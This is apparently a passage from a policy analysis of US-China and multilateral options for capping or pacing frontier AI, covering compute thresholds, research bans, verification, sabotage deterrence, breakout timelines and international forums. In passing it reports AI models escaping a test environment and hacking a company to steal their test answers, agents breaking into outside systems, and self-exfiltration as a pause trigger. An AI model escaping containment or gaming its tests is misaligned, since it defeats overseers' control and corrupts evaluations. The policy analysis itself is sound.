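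The remaining penalties are those each government can impose alone. The draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A government could take such actions on credible evidence, normally as a last resort, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The United States, for example, would find that promise hard to keep if a data centre on its own territory were bombed.

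Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement, and that it would give up the American lead and might expose secrets. The draft is still useful because it shows how much a serious halt would require.

### Why a cap weakens

A fixed cap loosens as algorithms improve. The draft uses the same threefold yearly gain in efficiency as the earlier examples, so after *t* years a capped run would match a present-day run of

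cap × 3^t

To keep capability level, governments would have to lower every limit at the same rate.

| Years after the start | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth in starting-year terms | Ceiling that would keep capability level | Largest unmonitored group of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 H100s |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 H100s |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² | A fifth of an H100 |

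By the fourth year, inspectors would be looking for something about as powerful as a good gaming computer. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed.

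### Restricting the research itself

A lasting cap therefore needs limits on research into better training methods, and the draft includes them. The draft would also ban research into better AI chips and into training across scattered sites, but it would not restrict applications such as drug discovery.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how rivals could check such a ban. Violations would leave little physical evidence, since about half the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. But some ideas work only at large scale, so a violator would eventually need a bigger site to test them.

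The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms. They are meant to find secret projects, monitor known developers, check declared chips or stop dangerous knowledge from spreading. Four look the most useful:

- **Rewards for whistleblowers.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families.
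- **Intelligence gathering.** Agencies would watch known experts and look for secret hiring or chip rentals.
- **Automated code review.** An AI system would read a developer's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research. Inspectors would have to be sure that the developer had submitted all its code and had not tricked the reviewer.
- **Review of large training runs.** Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in runs at declared data centres. A cheat could still invent a method in secret but could not easily use it on the biggest machines.

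Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If work fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, algorithms would improve by about 12% a year, and a cap would take ten times as long to weaken. Progress would probably slow less than this, because the people who kept working could be the most capable or have government backing.

AI agents make a ban on AI research harder to verify. Human experts are few enough to monitor, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, but AI agents can be copied and need only chips to run. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure whether governments could verify a ban at all. A ban would also face a legal challenge in the United States. American law treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, but the Supreme Court has never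 ruled on whether that violates free speech.

### The request to pace automated research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Some of the most senior signatories were Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Staff at Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also signed, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*.

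They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down yet. They feared that AI systems would soon design their successors faster than people could understand or control the results. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own test.

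The developers also face a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), because a company that slowed alone would lose ground to less careful ones. Short pauses are still possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training new models after their July incidents and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

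The statement does not define "pace". Governments could limit the share of compute that AI agents spend on AI research, set a minimum interval between model generations, or require a named person to approve each new generation. Each rule would require different evidence to verify compliance. Amodo, which is building verification equipment, says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims to check first.

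The US government was unreceptive. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Trump has since been blunter: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.). The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws were more sympathetic, and urged the developers in a letter to coordinate a slower pace themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). Companies that did so without government backing might face antitrust suits.

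China had shown no sign of wanting to slow down when the statement appeared, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). China became openly hostile in September, after Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fear-mongering" would only disrupt global governance (*Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, Xinhua, 2026). The essay had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Beijing was therefore unlikely to see the call for a slowdown as an offer.

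In December, Chinese experts were still resisting calls to slow frontier AI research. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount."

There is a small opening for agreement between the United States and China. In a post around the start of September, Chinese state television set two conditions for AI talks. The two countries should separate genuine security threats from competition, and American rules should bind American companies too. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of seriously harmful capabilities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's objection was that China would not join in, so a Chinese offer would at least test whether he meant it. However, the plans for the November dialogue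 included no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Answering a breach

If one government broke a limit, the other's mildest response would be to suspend its own restraint. It could do this immediately, without anyone's permission, and in proportion to the breach. If China exceeded a cap by a factor of two, the United States could raise its own cap by the same factor. The earlier detection-delay formula assumes this punishment. It deters a government that fears a joint race, but it is also dangerous in itself.

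Sanctions and chip controls would punish the violator without adding to the danger. But Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten China with, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earth metals, as it did in 2025. The two governments would also have to agree that a breach had occurred, or the accuser would at least have to persuade others. When Washington threatened sanctions over claims that the Chinese developer Moonshot had distilled American models, China's commerce ministry flatly denied the claims, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

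Controls on chipmaking machines would last longer, but they depend on allies such as the Netherlands. According to Fudan University, a US House committee has advanced a bill, the MATCH Act, to align allies' controls with US ones. Chip controls can also undermine a compute cap by encouraging developers to use compute more efficiently, which makes a limit on FLOP less restrictive. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan listed limited access to compute among the reasons Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency.

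### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher kind of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty, and they think it already describes the position of the major powers. The argument runs as follows:

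1. A country that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could destroy them. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival.
2. They would probably learn of such a project in time, because large data centres are visible and AI companies are vulnerable to spies.
3. They could disable it. They might start by covertly corrupting a training run, then attack the site's power or cooling, and finally bomb it.
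4. They would rather take the risks of sabotage than let the project succeed, and the country behind it knows this.
5. No country therefore gains by openly dashing for superintelligence.

The first premise is plausible if leaders believe in superintelligence, but many officials still do not. The others are harder to defend.

AI improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so it is unclear what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that the main danger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement, and that governments should tell each other which projects they would not tolerate. That helps, but developers already automate much of their research, so governments would have to decide how much automation to tolerate, using incomplete intelligence about rival projects.

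A developer could also hide a project underground or spread it across many sites. According to the paper, burying a large data centre would take years and add to its cost, and would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff. This is a good answer for a project that needs a million chips, but it gets weaker every year as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Sabotage also can't destroy a model if its developer has stored copies elsewhere.

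Escalation is the strongest objection, because bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Under the proposal, governments would agree on a ladder of responses that begins with covert cyberattacks, and they would build data centres far from cities. They would also be transparent about their projects, so that nobody attacks a harmless one. Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These are discouraging, because none of the targets belonged to a nuclear-armed state and Iran rebuilt after Stuxnet.

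MAIM would also make accidents more dangerous. In 2026, American AI agents repeatedly broke into outside systems by mistake. If one of them broke into a Chinese training site while Beijing was expecting sabotage, China might retaliate before anyone explained that it was an accident. Governments that rely on the threat of sabotage therefore need an incident channel even more than others do.

Covert sabotage is therefore a believable threat against a few very large projects, but air strikes are much less believable. MAIM might discourage an open rush to superintelligence, but it would not reliably enforce a cap.

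### If one side leaves with its chips

Suppose that both countries have kept to a cap and China leaves without warning. It connects 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little under half of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, and starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, this takes

10²⁷ / (500,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

If preparing the sites took a month and refining and testing the model took another, China would have its new model in about four months in total. If the United States took a month to notice and another to decide what to do, it would have two months left to act. The preparation times are guesses, but comparing China's timeline with the American one shows which safeguards would help most.

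| What China has when it leaves | Preparation | Training | Refining and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips, ready to use | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| The same, but algorithms are nine times as efficient | 1 month | 6 days | 1 month | About 2 months |
| 500,000 chips without fast links between them | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| Only 100,000 working chips | 1 month | 9½ months | 1 month | 11½ months |
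| No chips, but factories with Huawei's 2026 output | 8 months | 2 months | 1 month | 11 months |

Removing the fast links or most of the chips would gain several months. Removing the factories as well would gain far more, perhaps a decade according to Scher and colleagues, but people would lose most of the AI services they use now. Their draft leaves the chips in place for that reason. Under the draft, a departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, but a government planning a breakout would refuse. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but few governments would let a rival shut down part of their economy.

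All these times would be much shorter if China already had a model almost good enough to automate AI research when the cap took effect. A further 10²⁵ FLOP of training might then be enough, and 500,000 chips could do that in 14 hours.

The United States could also respond by racing. It would need three months with its million chips, so if it started in the third month, it would finish a month after China. If the United States left first, it would finish in three months, while China would need six months with its 500,000 chips if it reacted just as slowly. China therefore has more to fear from a breakout and more reason to demand that chips be dismantled, while the United States would want to keep its own chips as insurance.

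American officials may prefer to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, estimated the US lead at six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. That lead would not protect against an American company losing control of its own model, even though it sounds safer than two months' warning.

### What could start before the end of 2028

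A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a ban on research and the collection of every small group of chips aren't feasible in the short term, because the two governments don't want them and inspectors couldn't verify them.

They could, however, tell each other in advance about their largest training runs. Scher and colleagues place this early in their staged plan, along with yearly confidential reports on what the most consequential systems are for, what hardware they use and where it is. The notices would reveal some of each side's plans, but neither side would have to slow down.

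A short emergency pause is the most ambitious limit that looks feasible. The governments would agree beforehand which events justify a pause, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's control, and each would then switch off its few largest training sites for 60 days. Human inspectors could already check that the chips were off. A party that cheated by running a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would gain little, because it could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, or 2% of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Each government would first need clear legal power to stop a private company's internal training. The US government would need either a new law from Congress or an interpretation of existing law that would survive a court challenge.

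The two governments can only prepare for anything stricter. The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the bilateral dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress proposes a working group on pacing and a narrow shared definition of a "genuine security threat". Chinese state television has asked for that distinction, so the definition would be a sensible first item. Both governments should also start keeping records of who owns their advanced chips.

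## Agreements among more than two powers

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most, but not all, of the world's AI development. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for other countries. If those countries held the same share of all frontier AI chips, they would have about 2 million H100-equivalents. Just 200,000 of those, at 40% of peak speed, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. A developer that disliked a US-China limit might therefore move to a third country.

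Wider groups can close such loopholes, spread common rules and provide experts who work for neither rival. Two governments can agree faster and share fewer secrets than a wider group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined both approaches. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation committee, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The other countries then bargained for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

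### What the existing forums can do

| Forum | Members | Powers | Verification | US position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assesses evidence | None | Voted against appointing it | Voted for it |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion | None | Takes part at working level | Takes part |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories | Aligns technical standards, supports open-source AI | None listed | Opposes it | Founder and host |
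| Council of Europe convention | European and some other states | Binding human rights duties, with wide exemptions | Governments report on themselves | Signed in 2024, has not ratified | Has not signed |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The G20: 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Political promises | Independent checks on developers, not yet defined | Rejects global governance of AI | Wants AI "under human control" |

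The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The meeting ended with a general call for inclusive governance and no binding commitments. In the written consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The post found very little in the statements about how to keep AI from threatening peace or security. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet given it a mandate beyond that.

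The scientific panel was more useful. It warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The United States voted against the panel when the General Assembly appointed it in February by 117 votes to 2, but scientists from both powers sit on it, so either government could cite its findings without appearing to accept the other's.

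WAICO is China's own project. In Shanghai on 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026), and China ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source development, according to a notice from RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). None of these functions would reveal what a developer does in its data centres.

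Participants in a Brookings discussion in July said that WAICO was mostly about appearances, had produced no clear commitments, and had no Western members and few African ones. They were right about the commitments, but the point about Africa looks wrong, since *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, counts ten African founders.

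In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the American camp, Pax Silica, and the Chinese one, WAICO. Pax Silica is a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories. Kazakhstan joined it in June and WAICO three weeks later, which suggests that some smaller states would rather not choose. Werbach expects American hostility to global governance to increase China's influence in international organisations, but thinks these organisations may matter less.

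The only binding treaty of the five comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of the European Union, 2024) exempts national security, defence and most research on unreleased systems, so it does not cover military AI or most of what happens inside a frontier developer. Governments report to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

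### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
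- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

The first two guardrails are close to what Washington and Beijing have already said to each other about human control and incident warnings. Independent checks will be harder. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It also sees no incentive for the United States to sign a treaty constraining an industry it could regulate at home. The compact could avoid part of this problem by letting each country appoint its own checkers, much as American developers have already agreed to hire outside auditors. Foreign governments would then have to decide how much to trust the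 results.

In November 2023, Britain brought the United States and China together to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the joint declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. It is therefore plausible that both powers would sign a short Manchester text on human control and incident reporting, but not one that provided for foreign inspectors.

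### Referees, suppliers and early adopters

Other states can host talks on neutral ground or act as technical referees. A referee could hold the secret tasks used in a joint test, or guard the sealed facility used to check a data centre's work. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker and has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. But Britain shares intelligence with the United States, so Beijing might assume that Washington would see whatever British testers saw. Singapore or Switzerland would be easier to accept as host, and British experts could still help to design the tests.

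A smaller state can help prepare for a treaty before the major powers negotiate it, as Sweden did for the complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1976 it persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists from East and West, who worked out how to share data on underground explosions and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated the ban between 1994 and 1996, they could build on a monitoring system that scientists had already tried. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its sensors detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests.

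The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have a different kind of influence, because nobody can make the most advanced AI chips without their machines, factories, memory or chemicals. They could in theory sell only to buyers who accepted monitoring, but they have mostly used this leverage in support of the United States. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines to China, and the Netherlands and Japan both tightened their export controls in 2023. Pressuring the United States in the same way would be much riskier for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which rely on American military support.

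China can also retaliate. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China blocked exports of the company's chips from its territory. European carmakers soon ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order within two months.

These four could do more by reporting what they ship than by threatening to withhold it. They could give Washington and Beijing identical quarterly figures for the machines, memory and finished chips they had delivered to each country. China would gain most, since it has no good way to collect these figures itself. Pax Silica plans a related system to track shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs, according to Tanner and colleagues. Beijing is unlikely to trust a system that Washington pays for, but another operator could copy the technology.

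Smaller states can also adopt rules first and hope that the great powers follow. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models because they want to sell in Europe. However, Chatham House finds that few other governments have copied EU rules on AI, and the EU itself has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will instead seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. British legislation could therefore be delayed if the G20 talks stall.

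The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that a rule adopted early by other countries can influence a great power that doesn't join, though perhaps not in wartime. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, China and Russia did not. The United States still restricted its own use of mines for years, then supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

### Where Russia stands

Russia is a founding member of WAICO. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of its presidential office, signed the agreement, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the ceremony. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. As a G20 member, Russia could block the Manchester Compact.

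Russia has few frontier AI chips, so a limit on training could start without it if exporters kept large numbers of chips out of the country. Military AI is different because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and has resisted rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on these weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Washington and Beijing should therefore leave Russia out of any early deal on data centres but bring it into talks on nuclear command.

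### Does agreement need a crisis?

Chatham House gives four reasons why governments are unlikely to act before a crisis: US-China rivalry, weak international institutions, companies with far more money and expertise than their regulators, and a declining ability to agree on facts. It concludes that durable governance of AI may come only after a crisis, when the political damage from inaction clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordination.

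Past agreements give this mixed support.

| Agreement | What came before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No crisis, but a year and a half of joint research | Twelve countries, including both superpowers, banned military bases and allowed inspections anywhere on the continent |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, two months after governments had signed a framework treaty | Countries phased out nearly all the main ozone-destroying chemicals |
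| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Eight years of slow revision, then the SARS epidemic of 2003 | Governments agreed two years after SARS |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | Governments took five years and left the sharing of pathogens to a later annex |
| No binding treaty | The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which did about $10 billion of damage | Western governments blamed Russia, which denied it |

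The nuclear accident convention, which governments adopted five months after Chernobyl, also supports Chatham House's argument. But the Antarctic Treaty shows that rivals can accept even inspections without a crisis, at least where they have little to lose. The United States and China likewise announced their incident channel before any AI catastrophe. Chatham House is therefore too pessimistic about modest arrangements. Its argument is more convincing for strict limits on frontier AI, which would require both powers to give up a great deal.

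A crisis may not be enough either. After NotPetya, governments disagreed about who was responsible, and a similar dispute over an AI disaster would make cooperation harder.

Preparation can reduce this danger and make coordination easier when a crisis comes. Aviation offers a model for investigating incidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, the countries of its manufacturer and operator can send representatives, and the investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days. Governments could agree on similar rules for AI now, name a neutral laboratory to preserve the logs, and decide in advance who may see them. They could also draft emergency measures, as health officials had partly done before SARS. Governments could do all this without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

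### Weak texts and shared facts

Critics say that forums with many members produce the weakest text that everyone can accept. Chatham House raises this objection to the UN, where governments often work by consensus. A simple model shows the problem. Suppose each government has a maximum strictness that it would accept, somewhere between 0 and 10, and that these maximums are random and evenly spread. The strictest text that all *n* governments accept then averages

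10 / (n + 1)

That is 3.3 for two governments, 0.45 for the G20's 21 members and 0.05 for all 193 members of the UN.

Real governments' positions are not random, though. The United States and China are probably among the least willing to limit frontier AI because they would give up the most, so adding other countries might hardly weaken the text. Inducements can also persuade reluctant governments. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries got ten extra years to comply and later a fund to help them. Adding countries is more likely to weaken the text on human rights, which the EU stressed in Geneva and the joint statement of the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention.

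Defenders of wide forums reply that such forums provide legitimacy and shared facts. Legitimacy matters in practice because third countries would have to enforce parts of any limit, such as checks on data centres they host, and they are more likely to enforce rules they helped to write. On shared facts, Chatham House itself argues that international agreements cannot proceed without a common basic assessment of risk, which the UN panel is trying to provide. Climate science is an encouraging but limited precedent. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

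Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly could achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific matters, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. If the two countries define a serious AI incident for their own channel, the G20 could adopt that definition in 2027 without requiring any country to admit inspectors.
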